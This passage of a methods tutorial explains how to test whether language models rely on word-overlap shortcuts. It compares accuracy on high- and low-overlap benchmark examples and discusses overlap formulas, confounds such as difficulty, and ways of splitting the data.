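# Measuring Shortcut Reliance by Comparing Accuracy on High-Overlap and Low-Overlap Test Examples

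## What the comparison is and why a gap can indicate a shortcut

Comparing a language model's accuracy on high-overlap and low-overlap test examples is a way to check whether its benchmark score depends on matching words. A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with known answers. In many benchmarks, each example has two parts, such as a question and a passage or a pair of sentences, and an overlap score measures how many words (or other units) the two parts share. When a model is clearly more accurate on high-overlap examples than on low-overlap ones, word matching is a possible explanation, but not the only one.

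*Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2021) gives two questions about a short passage on the iPod. The passage says that the iPod is a respected entertainment device that has also found acceptance in business, and that the Royal and Western Infirmaries in Glasgow, Scotland, train new staff with it. One question is "Where is Royal and Western Infirmaries located?" Five of its eight tokens (counting the question mark) also occur in the passage, an overlap of 0.62. A model can answer "Glasgow" without understanding anything about hospitals or iPods, by finding where the question's words cluster in the passage and picking a place name beside them.

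The other question is "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" Four of its fourteen tokens ("in", "have", "iPods" and a comma) also appear in the passage, an overlap of 0.29. Matching these tokens doesn't identify the answer. A reader has to recognize that "recreational" corresponds to "entertainment", exclude that use and name the other one, business. BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, incorrectly answered "entertainment".

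Word matching is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on much of a benchmark without doing the task the benchmark should test. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on ordinary benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The paper describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. As long as the test pictures keep the training layout, both rules give the same answers, so we can't tell from the test score which one the network learned.

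In a benchmark of real sentences, however, the shortcut's answer agrees with the right answer often but not always, so an ordinary test set already contains some examples where the two differ. The overlap comparison depends on these examples. They are too few to have much effect on average accuracy, and sorting by overlap is meant to separate them from the rest.

### The three tasks

Most of the evidence about overlap comes from three tasks.

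In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether it entails a second, the hypothesis. The large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI) use three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a pair of examples that show how a model can reach the right label by a shortcut. In the first, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A model that answers "entailment" whenever this happens gets the example right. In the second, the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge". It still contains every word of the hypothesis, but now the judge is the one paying, so "entailment" is wrong.

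Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain identical words but differ in meaning. The paper also examines Quora Question Pairs, a collection of about 400,000 pairs of real questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of those pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases, so the rule "same words, same meaning" is usually right even where it should be least reliable.

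In extractive question answering, a model gets a question and a passage and marks the span of the passage that answers the question. The iPod passage comes from the best-known dataset of this kind, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowd workers produced its 107,785 questions with answers from 536 Wikipedia articles. They were urged to use their own words, and copying from the passage was disabled, but there was still plenty of overlap between the questions and the passages.

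Extractive answers are usually scored with exact match and word-level F1. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model selects "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Both of the model's words are in the reference, and two of the reference's four words (leaving out "the") are in the answer, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67.

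### The procedure

The comparison has five steps.

1. Score every test example for overlap. For SQuAD, Shinoda and colleagues divide the number of question tokens that also occur in the passage by the total number of tokens in the question.
2. Sort the examples by that score. The examples with the highest scores form the high-overlap end, those with the lowest the low-overlap end.
3. Cut the sorted list into an easy subset, on which the suspected shortcut should help, and a hard subset, on which it should not. Often these are simply the high-overlap and low-overlap ends, but not always.
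4. Evaluate the model on each subset separately.
5. Subtract the accuracy on the hard subset from the accuracy on the easy subset. The result, in percentage points, is the accuracy gap.

Shinoda and colleagues split their data into easy and hard subsets at an overlap of 0.3. On the development data, BERT-base reached an exact match of 80.7% on the easy subset and 72.3% on the hard subset, a gap of 8.4 points. On the test data, the same model scored 73.2% and 70.9%, a gap of 2.3 points. The gap therefore does not depend on the model alone.

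The five steps are not specific to word overlap. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) sets out nearly the same sequence for any feature that a program can compute from an example, and applies it to seven, including the answer's length and its position in the passage. Its final figure, called Prediction bias, is the distance between two confidence intervals rather than the difference between two accuracies. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports a relative drop instead. A fall from 80% to 72% is a gap of 8 points but a relative drop of 10%, so figures from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same measure.

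It is also useful to report both accuracies alongside the gap. Mikula and colleagues warn that a model can shrink its gap merely by getting worse on the easy subset. For example, a training change that lowers easy accuracy from 90% to 84% and leaves hard accuracy at 80% cuts the gap from 10 points to 4 without improving accuracy on either subset.

### Where the idea came from

Rajpurkar and colleagues made an early form of this comparison in the paper that introduced SQuAD. They sorted questions by how much the grammar of the question differed from that of the sentence containing the answer. To measure this, they took a word that both sentences share and traced the grammatical links from it to the question word in one sentence and to the answer in the other. Then they counted the insertions and deletions needed to turn one path into the other. Their logistic regression model became less accurate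 as this count rose, while human accuracy stayed level. They suggested that the rate of this decline could help show whether a model generalises in the right way.

A run of papers in 2018 and 2019 turned this comparison from a side remark into a regular practice by showing that high benchmark scores can rest on surface cues. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to label NLI examples from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label, even though the correct label depends on the premise. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as negation words in contradictions. The researchers then divided the test set into examples this classifier got right, called easy, and the rest, called hard. DIIN, one of the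 strongest NLI models of the time, scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

According to that paper, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, a rule that predicts "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis would be right about 96% of the time it applies, though it would apply to only about 3% of the dataset. In the same year, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) extended the division into easy and hard subsets to twelve reading datasets.

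*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT on a task in which a model sees a claim and a reason and picks which of two further statements, called warrants, connects them. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below untrained humans. Given only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, it still reached 71%. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every example with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that words such as "not" no longer helped identify the right answer. BERT's best run fell to 53%, where guessing would get 50%.

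McCoy and colleagues examined word overlap in the MNLI training set, as Niven and Kao had done with single words. They counted 2,158 examples that support the rule "if all the words match, the label is entailment" and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time. A model that learned the rule would rarely be penalized for it during training. All four NLI models they tested scored well on MNLI, but most of their accuracies were below 10% on sentences from the HANS challenge set that were built so the rule gives the wrong answer.

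These models are old, but some of this persists in current ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from NLI test examples and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. On MNLI, every system that answers directly kept between 36% and 72%. On ANLI, a benchmark whose writers set out to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, the range was 14% to 29%. Memorised test examples could in principle explain this, so they wrote 368 new ones that no model could have seen. All eight large language models in the study kept more of their accuracy on new examples in MNLI's style than on new examples without its cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception to the contrast between the benchmarks. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 examples per task.

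The cues in that study are mostly telltale words in the hypothesis. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined overlap itself and found that shared words still distort how similar two sentences look in the internal representations of models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, at every depth of the network.

### What a gap is made of

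Suppose a model answers a share r of the examples in a subset by applying the shortcut, and answers the rest in some other way. Call r the model's reliance on the shortcut, the degree to which its answers come from that rule. Where the model applies the shortcut, the answer is right at rate s. Everywhere else the model is right at rate c. Accuracy in the subset is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each applies:

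> accuracy = r·s + (1 − r)·c

Write this down once for the easy subset and once for the hard one, with the same r in both, and subtract:

> accuracy gap = r·(s_easy − s_hard) + (1 − r)·(c_easy − c_hard)

The comparison is meant to measure the term containing s, which is large if the model relies on the shortcut and the shortcut works much better in the easy subset than in the hard one. The term containing c is unrelated to the shortcut and is positive whenever the easy subset is easier for any other reason. The gap is the sum of the two terms, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

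Here are two models with the same gap.

| | r | s (easy / hard) | c (easy / hard) | Accuracy (easy / hard) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 90% / 80% | 10 points |
| Model B | 0 | does not matter | 0.95 / 0.85 | 95% / 85% | 10 points |

Model A uses the shortcut on a fifth of the examples in each subset. The shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of those examples in the easy subset and 40% in the hard subset, and the model is 90% accurate on all other examples. Its accuracy is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.90 in the easy subset and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80 in the hard subset. Model B never uses the shortcut, but it is less accurate on the hard subset because those examples are more difficult, as they might be for a person. If its accuracies are also 0.90 and 0.80, neither the gap nor the two separate accuracies can distinguish shortcut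 reliance from difficulty.

The most obvious confound is difficulty. A confound is a property that varies with overlap and also affects accuracy, so an experimenter can mistake its effect for reliance on the shortcut. The low-overlap iPod question uses "recreational" where the passage uses "entertainment". This reduces the overlap, but it also means the question requires knowledge of synonyms that the other question does not. BERT-base's wrong answer is equally consistent with a model that selects words near a match and a model that uses the passage's meaning but fails to connect the two words.

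In the SQuAD paper, human accuracy stays level across the sorted list. This means the examples at one end are probably not harder in themselves, so a fall in the model's accuracy needs another explanation. Mikula and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the human gap alongside the model's. Level human accuracy is good evidence but not proof, because an example can be hard for a model without being hard for a person.

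### When a gap can count as reliance

To turn a gap into an estimate of r, the experimenter has to assume that c is the same in both subsets. The second part of the equation then drops out, and

> r = accuracy gap / (s_easy − s_hard)

For Model A this gives 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2, the correct value. But the result depends on s. If the shortcut were right on 70% of the easy subset and 50% of the hard one, the same 10-point gap would mean the model used it on half of all examples. Because s_easy − s_hard cannot exceed 1, a 10-point gap with equal c implies a reliance of at least 10%.

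If someone can write a shortcut down as a definite rule, they can measure s by running the rule on each subset and counting how often it is right. For single-word cues, Niven and Kao define productivity, which is how often a cue points to the right answer when it applies, and coverage, which is the share of the dataset to which it applies. In their argument task, picking the warrant that contains "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. Productivity corresponds to s, and coverage limits r because a model cannot use a cue that is absent.

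In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues concluded from DIIN's 20.7-point gap on SNLI that NLI models like it rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. Their easy subset consists of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right, so for that classifier's answers s is 1 in the easy subset and 0 in the hard one. If c were equal in both subsets, and DIIN read the clues exactly as the classifier did, the gap would equal r. DIIN would then be answering about 21% of the examples from clues and getting about 92% of the others right. That would be a real weakness, but a smaller one than "heavily" suggests. If the hard examples are also harder for reasons unrelated to the clues, 21% is too high an estimate.

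The rate s in the equation is the shortcut's success rate on the examples where the model uses it, which may differ from its success rate across the whole subset. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied less on the word "not" than two simpler models did, and inferred that BERT had learned when to ignore the word. If a model ignores the shortcut where it would fail, s_hard is higher than the shortcut's success rate across the whole hard subset. The gap is then smaller for the same r, so using the whole-subset rate would underestimate r.

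The other assumption is that r is the same in both subsets. For overlap this is doubtful, because a rule like "the words match, so it is entailment" doesn't apply when the words do not match. Suppose a model uses the shortcut on 20% of the easy subset and never in the hard one, where s_easy is 0.9 and c is 0.9 in both subsets. The model scores 90% in both, so the gap is zero even though it relies on the shortcut for some easy examples.

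Each accuracy is estimated from a limited number of examples, so the experimenter must also rule out chance as the explanation for the gap.

### What the comparison costs and what it needs

The method rests on many assumptions, and its main appeal is that it takes little work and needs no new data. Anyone who has saved a model's predictions on a benchmark can compute an overlap score for each example in a few lines of code and measure the gap without running the model again. The same predictions can then be used to test for other suspected shortcuts. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues paid for five human judgments on each candidate sentence pair to build their paraphrase dataset. Another advantage is that people wrote the benchmark examples, so a low score on the hard subset does not come from odd sentences produced by a template.

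The comparison cannot find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because the experimenter chooses the score based on a guess about what the model might be doing. Štefánik and colleagues likewise note that shortcuts in general are difficult to identify, and that people can test for one only once they know of it.

Results on SQuAD show that a test for one shortcut can miss another. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) checked several reading benchmarks by training models on examples in which either the question or the passage carried no useful information. On some of the benchmarks, these models did nearly as well as models given both. On SQuAD, a model scored an F1 of 4.0% with only the question and 14.8% with only the passage, against 79.1% with both, and on this evidence Kaushik and Lipton judged the dataset unusually well designed. But their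 test cannot detect a model that searches the passage for the question's words, because that shortcut requires both. Three years later, the overlap score revealed a gap on the same dataset. The overlap score also misses some shortcuts. For example, a model can favour answers in the first two sentences of a passage, as other researchers have documented on SQuAD, without showing an overlap gap.

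## Choosing and computing the overlap score

An overlap comparison can detect only a shortcut whose success rises and falls with the overlap score. The score therefore has to match the suspected shortcut, so it helps to write the shortcut as a rule before choosing a formula. For example, "predict entailment if every hypothesis word is in the premise" and "pick the phrase closest to the question's words" both describe word matching but need different scores.

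### The formulas

*Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) gives an NLI pair with the premise "A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill" and the hypothesis "A little kid in blue sledding". Ignoring capitals, the premise has ten distinct words, since "a" occurs twice, and the hypothesis has six, all of which are also in the premise.

Let a be the number of distinct words in the hypothesis (or question), b the number in the premise (or passage), and k the number they share. Here a = 6, b = 10 and k = 6.

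| Score | Formula | Sledding pair | How length enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word coverage | k / a | 6/6 = 1.0 | Tends to rise as the premise gets longer |
| Shared words over the shorter text | k / min(a, b) | 6/6 = 1.0 | Tends to rise as the longer text gets longer |
| Jaccard | k / (a + b − k) | 6/10 = 0.6 | Cannot exceed the shorter length divided by the longer |
| Raw count | k | 6 | Tends to rise with the length of either text |
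| TF-IDF cosine | Σuᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²) | 0.77 if all words weigh the same | Falls as one text adds words the other lacks |
| Edit distance | fewest single-character changes that turn one text into the other | 21 | Is never less than the difference in length |
| Bigram coverage | shared pairs of adjacent words / pairs in the hypothesis | 4/5 = 0.8 | Tends to rise as the premise gets longer |

Word coverage is highest when the hypothesis adds no new words, whatever else the premise contains. Jaccard is highest when the two texts have the same vocabulary, so the premise's four extra words ("is", "down", "snowy" and "hill") lower it to 0.6. Bigram coverage is higher when the hypothesis also keeps the premise's words next to each other. Of the hypothesis's five adjacent pairs, only "blue sledding" is missing from the premise, which has "is" between the two words.

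With TF-IDF cosine, shared rare words raise the score more than shared common words. Each word in a text gets a weight, usually the number of times it occurs there multiplied by log(N/d), where N is the number of documents in a collection and d is the number that contain the word. In the formula, u and v are the two texts' lists of weights. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word found in all of them has weight 0, one found in 1,000 has weight 2.3, and one found in 10 has weight 6.9. A match on the word found in 10 documents adds about nine times as much to the numerator as a match on the word found in 1,000. The score also depends on the collection. Mikula and colleagues computed their weights from all the SQuAD passages, while *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) used one vocabulary of 6,481 terms drawn from the conversations it compared.

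A high edit distance means low overlap. Turning the sledding premise into its hypothesis takes 21 character deletions, three for "is" and its space and 18 for "down a snowy hill" and its spaces. Turning "The actor was paid by the judge" into "The judge was paid by the actor" takes only 10 substitutions. By edit distance, the reversed pair is therefore more alike than the sledding pair, even though every word of the sledding hypothesis comes from its premise.

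### How text length distorts a score

The raw count is the score most affected by question length. A five-word question whose words all occur in the passage scores 5, and a twenty-word question with eight matches scores 8. Word coverage reverses their order, scoring them 1.0 and 0.4. Sorting by the raw count therefore puts many long questions at the high-overlap end, so any effect of question length on accuracy becomes part of the accuracy gap between high-overlap and low-overlap examples.

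Jaccard has the opposite problem when one text is much longer than the other. When all 10 distinct words of a question appear in the passage, Jaccard is 0.2 if the passage has 50 distinct words and 0.1 if it has 100, even though the question's wording is equally close to the passage in both cases. Sorting a reading benchmark by Jaccard therefore partly sorts it by passage length, with short passages at the top. Jaccard works better for two sentences of similar length, as in paraphrase detection.

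Word coverage corrects for the length of the question but not the length of the passage. A longer passage is more likely to contain any given word, and a document of many thousands of words will contain nearly every common word in the question. For long documents, it makes more sense to compare the question with the sentence that contains the answer.

Edit distance grows with sentence length too. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, used it to measure overlap on five datasets of sentence pairs. Four of the datasets average 7 to 9 tokens a sentence and have mean distances between 6 and 27. The fifth averages 16 tokens and has a mean distance of 101. Some of that difference reflects lower overlap, because the fifth dataset consists of natural sentences while the others mostly swap a word or two, but some of it comes from length alone. Sanchez-Bayona and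 Agerri preferred edit distance to Jaccard because they held that Jaccard works more at the level of meaning. That is a poor reason, since Jaccard only checks whether words are identical. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text would have removed much of the length effect.

### Choices before the calculation

In NLI and paraphrase detection, an example has only two texts to compare. A question answering example has a question, a passage, an answer, the sentence around the answer and, in multiple-choice tests, the answer options, so the score's designer must choose which to compare. Mikula and colleagues use three combinations. One score counts the words that the question and passage share, another is the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of the question and answer, and the third counts the words between the answer and the nearest question word in the passage. The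 third best fits a model that finds the question's words in the passage and picks a name beside them, because a score over the whole passage ignores where the matches are.

**Direction.** Word coverage depends on which text's words are being counted. All of the sledding hypothesis is in the premise, but only six of the premise's ten distinct words are in the hypothesis. The shortcut is "every hypothesis word is in the premise, so it is entailment", so the score should measure coverage of the hypothesis. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) avoids choosing a direction by dividing by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. This usually gives the same result in NLI, where the hypothesis tends to be shorter, but it gives too high a score when the hypothesis is longer. For the premise "The actor slept" and the hypothesis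 "The actor slept in the garden behind the old theatre", the formula gives 3/3 = 1.0. Coverage of the hypothesis is 3/8, or 0.38, which reflects how much the hypothesis adds to the premise.

**Repeated words and punctuation.** The formulas above count distinct words, but many programs count every occurrence. Rajaee and colleagues' example scores don't all follow one rule. They list the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug" as fully covered by a premise that contains "man" only once, so one premise word can match two hypothesis words. Another hypothesis has fourteen words, including "a" twice, and the only word it shares with its premise is "a", which the premise contains once. That hypothesis would score 2/14 under the same rule, but its listed score is 1/14. How repeated words are counted matters most at the top of the scale, where it decides whether a hypothesis counts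 as fully covered. Counting punctuation also changes the score. Shinoda and colleagues count it, so the question about other uses for iPods scores 4/14, or 0.29, instead of 3/12, or 0.25.

**Words or lemmas.** A lemma is a word's dictionary form, so "used" and "use" have the same lemma. Shinoda and colleagues give three examples of SQuAD questions with low overlap scores. Matching lemmas instead of words raises the score of the first, about the iPod, from 0.29 to 0.43 (6/14), because the passage contains "used" and the question contains "use" twice. The second, "When did the BBC first change studios?", rises from 0.25 to 0.38 because the passage contains "studio". Both would move from the hard subset to the easy one at the paper's cut of 0.3. The third rises from 0.20 to exactly 0.30 and stays in the hard subset, but it would have moved too if "employees" had not been misspelled as "emplyees"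 in the question. Lemmas are the better choice if "studio" and "studios" would count as a match under the suspected shortcut, which is plausible for any modern language model.

Stop words are very common words such as "the", "in" and "is". Shinoda and colleagues keep them because even a shared stop word can help locate the right answer. For ALSQA, a test set of reading questions with high overlap, Bandel and colleagues drop function words and proper names, then match the remaining words by lemma. The rule about every hypothesis word applies to stop words too, so a test of that rule should keep them. Dropping them makes more sense for long passages, where nearly every stop word has a match. If half of a question's words are stop words, its coverage can then hardly fall below 0.5, and the score partly measures how many stop words the question has.

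In the sledding pair, dropping "a", "in", "is" and "down" leaves four words in the hypothesis and six in the premise. Coverage stays at 4/4 = 1.0 because every hypothesis word already matched. Jaccard rises from 0.6 to 4/6, or 0.67. But some stop-word lists don't include "down", and with one of those Jaccard falls from 0.6 to 4/7, or 0.57, so a paper should name the list it uses.

Removing stop words can change coverage a good deal when the overlap is low. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find a fact in a long text without the help of literal matches. One of its questions is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the answer is in the sentence "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The question and the sentence share only the word "to", so coverage is 1/6 with stop words and 0 without them.

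**Word order.** Most of these scores treat a text as an unordered collection of words. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) points out the same weakness in automatic grading, where a student's answer can share its words with the model answer and still reverse cause and effect. The HANS challenge set has three kinds of wrong inference that all have full word coverage, and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) gives an example of each:

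- "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". The words are the same but the order has changed.
- "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced", although the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
- "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" does not entail "The artist slept", which is a complete clause of the premise.

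Bigram coverage is 1.0 for the second and third pairs, so it can detect a model that relies on copied phrases. It is less effective at distinguishing the first pair from the sledding pair, where the inference is correct. Three of the four bigrams in "The lawyer visited the doctor" are also in the premise, which gives 0.75, close to the sledding pair's 0.8. The longest common subsequence separates these two pairs better. It is the largest number of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Divided by the length of the hypothesis, it is 6/6 for the sledding pair and 3/5 for the doctor and lawyer pair.

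**Synonyms.** None of the scores so far counts synonyms as overlap. Rajaee and colleagues list "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside" as an entailment with an overlap of zero. Zero is the right score for a shortcut based on matching identical words. An experimenter who suspects that a model matches related words needs a synonym dictionary or a score from an embedding model.

### When the score and the shortcut do not match

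Suppose a model answers half of a benchmark's questions by picking a name from the first two sentences of the passage. This works 70% of the time, and the model gets 90% of the other questions right. If the answer's position is unrelated to overlap, the shortcut works equally well on high-overlap and low-overlap examples. Accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 80% on both groups, so the gap is zero even though half of the answers come from a shortcut.

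A score that only partly matches the shortcut shows a smaller accuracy gap. Štefánik and colleagues measured ten question-answering models on SQuAD with several scores. When they split the questions by the distance between the answer and the nearest question word, accuracy fell by at least 4.1% to 11.6%, depending on the model. With the score they call "shared words", it fell by only 0.1% to 1.5%. These are relative drops between the bounds of confidence intervals, so they are cautious figures. BERT-base had the largest fall on both scores. Someone who used only the second score could have concluded that these models hardly depend on word matching. Some of the larger falls may be due to ordinary difficulty, because an answer far from any question word can be harder to find.

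These are reasonable pairings of shortcut and score:

| Suspected shortcut | Score that matches it |
|---|---|
| Predict entailment if every hypothesis word is in the premise | Word coverage of the hypothesis, with stop words kept |
| Predict entailment if the hypothesis copies a phrase | Bigram coverage |
| Call two sentences paraphrases if they use the same words | Jaccard |
| Pick the phrase nearest to the question's words | Distance from the answer to the nearest question word |
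| Pick an answer that repeats the question's rarer words | TF-IDF cosine of question and answer |

### Three meanings of "shared words"

The name of an overlap score doesn't specify how it was computed. Štefánik and colleagues credit the "shared words" shortcut to Shinoda and colleagues, whose score is the share of question tokens that also occur in the passage. Mikula and colleagues cite the same paper for their version, but they count the distinct words that the question and passage share. Mikula and colleagues also say the original finding was about overlap between the question and the correct answer. Štefánik and colleagues define the shortcut as the assumption that a correct answer must contain some of the question's words, but they ran the code from Mikula and colleagues, so their figures most likely come from the raw count of words shared by the question and passage.

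The three definitions give very different values for five of the SQuAD questions that Shinoda and colleagues print. The counts here include punctuation, as theirs do.

| Question | Share of question tokens in passage | Distinct tokens shared with passage | Words shared with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest quarterback before Manning | 0.88 | 13 | 0 |
| Location of the Infirmaries | 0.62 | 5 | 0 |
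| Other uses for iPods | 0.29 | 4 | 0 |
| First change of BBC studios | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Year of the Foxconn deaths | 0.20 | 2 | 0 |

The Infirmaries question has only one more shared token than the iPod question, but its share is more than twice as high because the iPod question is longer. Overlap with the answer can't sort these questions. A paper that reports reliance on "shared words" should give the formula and the two texts it compares, and ideally one worked example.

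### Checking the result with a second score

Because the results depend so much on the formula, it is worth repeating the comparison with a second score and reporting how closely the two scores agree. A simple way to measure this is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with the example's place in the sorted list and correlates the places. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no tendency for the orders to agree. For the five questions above, the share and the raw count have a rank correlation of 0.97, even though their values differ. Five hand-picked questions are weak evidence about the whole dataset, where question lengths vary more, but the calculation is the same.

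If the correlation between the two overlap scores is close to 1, they put nearly the same examples in the high- and low-overlap groups, so finding the accuracy gap again with the second score adds little. If the correlation is low and the gap appears with both scores, the result doesn't depend on one formula. If the gap appears with only one score, the claim should be limited to what that score measures. Correlating each score with text length is also useful, and essential for the raw count.

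An embedding model can supply a second score, but that score may reflect shared words as well as meaning. The model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists is meant to show how similar the texts are in meaning. In *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber sorted question-and-fact pairs by this cosine, averaged over five embedding models, to get a scale of similarity instead of a division into literal and non-literal matches. In their second most similar pair on one topic, the question is about the "best writing advice I got from my college classmate", and the fact repeats nine of the question's twelve words. A difference in accuracy between their high and low halves could therefore come from meaning or from shared words.

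Chen and Jacucci (2026), in *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding*, measured how closely embedding scores are tied to word-overlap scores. The task is to find the button or field on a screen that an instruction refers to, using the text attached to each element. On 32,646 steps from a set of Android tasks, Jaccard ranked the right element first 54.7% of the time, and the best of five embedding models did so 52.0% of the time. They then predicted when each embedding model would succeed, using only the element's rank under two word-matching scores, the number of elements on the screen and the type of label. Given one success and one failure, the success had the higher predicted probability 82% to 88% of the time. Some of this predictive power comes from the number of elements and the type of label rather than shared words, but an embedding score is still not an independent check on a word-overlap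 score.

Large embedding models have this problem too. Rizwan and colleagues tested two, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, on sets of three sentences. Each set had an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that shared many of the original's words but meant something else. The models nearly always placed the original closer to the paraphrase than to the third sentence when the third sentence named a different entity. They did much worse when it changed only a colour or a size, or who did what to whom. Reversed pairs like the judge and the actor also change who did what to whom, so an embedding score is likely to put them near the top as well.

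Embeddings capture some similarities that word counts miss. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, compared both kinds of score with a judge's decisions on whether models had reconstructed the original exam questions. On three benchmarks, embedding similarity rated an accepted reconstruction above a rejected one 66% to 79% of the time, compared with 62% to 75% for word overlap. However, embedding models can cut off long texts. The study's model reads at most 256 tokens and truncated 229 of the longest questions, and a reading passage can easily exceed that limit.

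An embedding cosine also has no natural zero. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models remember, unprompted, something the user mentioned earlier, and it reports both kinds of score. In the tasks about times and deadlines, the earlier remark and the later message that should bring it to mind have an average Jaccard of 0.001 after stop words and short words are removed. Their average cosine is 0.464, but the remark's cosine with the unrelated turns in between is slightly higher, at 0.473. The lack of a natural zero doesn't affect sorting, which uses only the order of the scores, but a fixed cut-off such as 0.3 would put nearly every pair on the same side.

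## Cutting the sorted examples into easy and hard subsets

After sorting the examples, the experimenter has to choose which ones count as easy and which as hard. This choice can double the accuracy gap. One way of choosing produces a huge gap even on a dataset where overlap makes almost no difference.

### Five ways to cut

Shinoda and colleagues split SQuAD at a fixed overlap threshold of 0.3. A fixed threshold defines a hard question the same way on every dataset, in this case as one with no more than 30% of its tokens in the passage. But it doesn't control the size of the subsets, so the same threshold might split one benchmark in half and leave only forty hard examples in another.

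A percentile cut instead fixes the size of each subset. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) is a toolkit for testing language models on chosen parts of a dataset, called slices. Users can take the bottom 10% and top 10% of examples under any scoring function with one line of code. The paper's worked example for NLI uses the difference in length between premise and hypothesis as the score, and the toolkit has a separate ready-made slice for overlap. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a similar toolkit, sorts examples by an attribute such as text length and takes the top or bottom 20%. Overlap is not among its four general attributes. Percentile subsets of equal size can differ a lot in overlap, since the top 10% might mean coverage above 0.9 in one dataset and above 0.6 in another.

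The experimenter can also divide the whole range of overlap into several bins and measure accuracy in each. This uses every example and shows how accuracy changes with overlap, but each bin contains few examples, so its accuracy estimate is noisy.

Another option is to try every possible threshold and keep the one with the largest gap. This can help because nobody knows beforehand how much overlap a shortcut needs. If the shortcut works only above 0.8, a cut at 0.3 fills the easy subset with many examples it doesn't help with. However, the largest of many gaps is partly due to chance, so a tuned threshold exaggerates the gap unless the experimenter measures it on fresh examples.

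Finally, a yes-or-no rule, such as whether every hypothesis word appears in the premise, divides the examples without a threshold. It is the natural choice when the suspected shortcut is itself a definite rule. However, the subsets can be very unequal. In SNLI, only about 3% of examples satisfy this rule.

Experimenters should choose the cut before they see the model's results. Even then, a gap between slices can be hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues compared seven systems that summarise news articles, sorting the examples by abstractiveness, the share of the reference summary's words or phrases that do not occur in the article. High abstractiveness therefore means low overlap. On the most abstractive slice, the neural model T5 and Lead-3, a rule that copies the first three sentences of the article, each scored 9 points below their own average. T5 may have been copying much as Lead-3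 does. But the metric, ROUGE-1, counts words shared with the reference, so both scores could also have fallen because the reference used words that the article did not.

### Ties and lopsided scores

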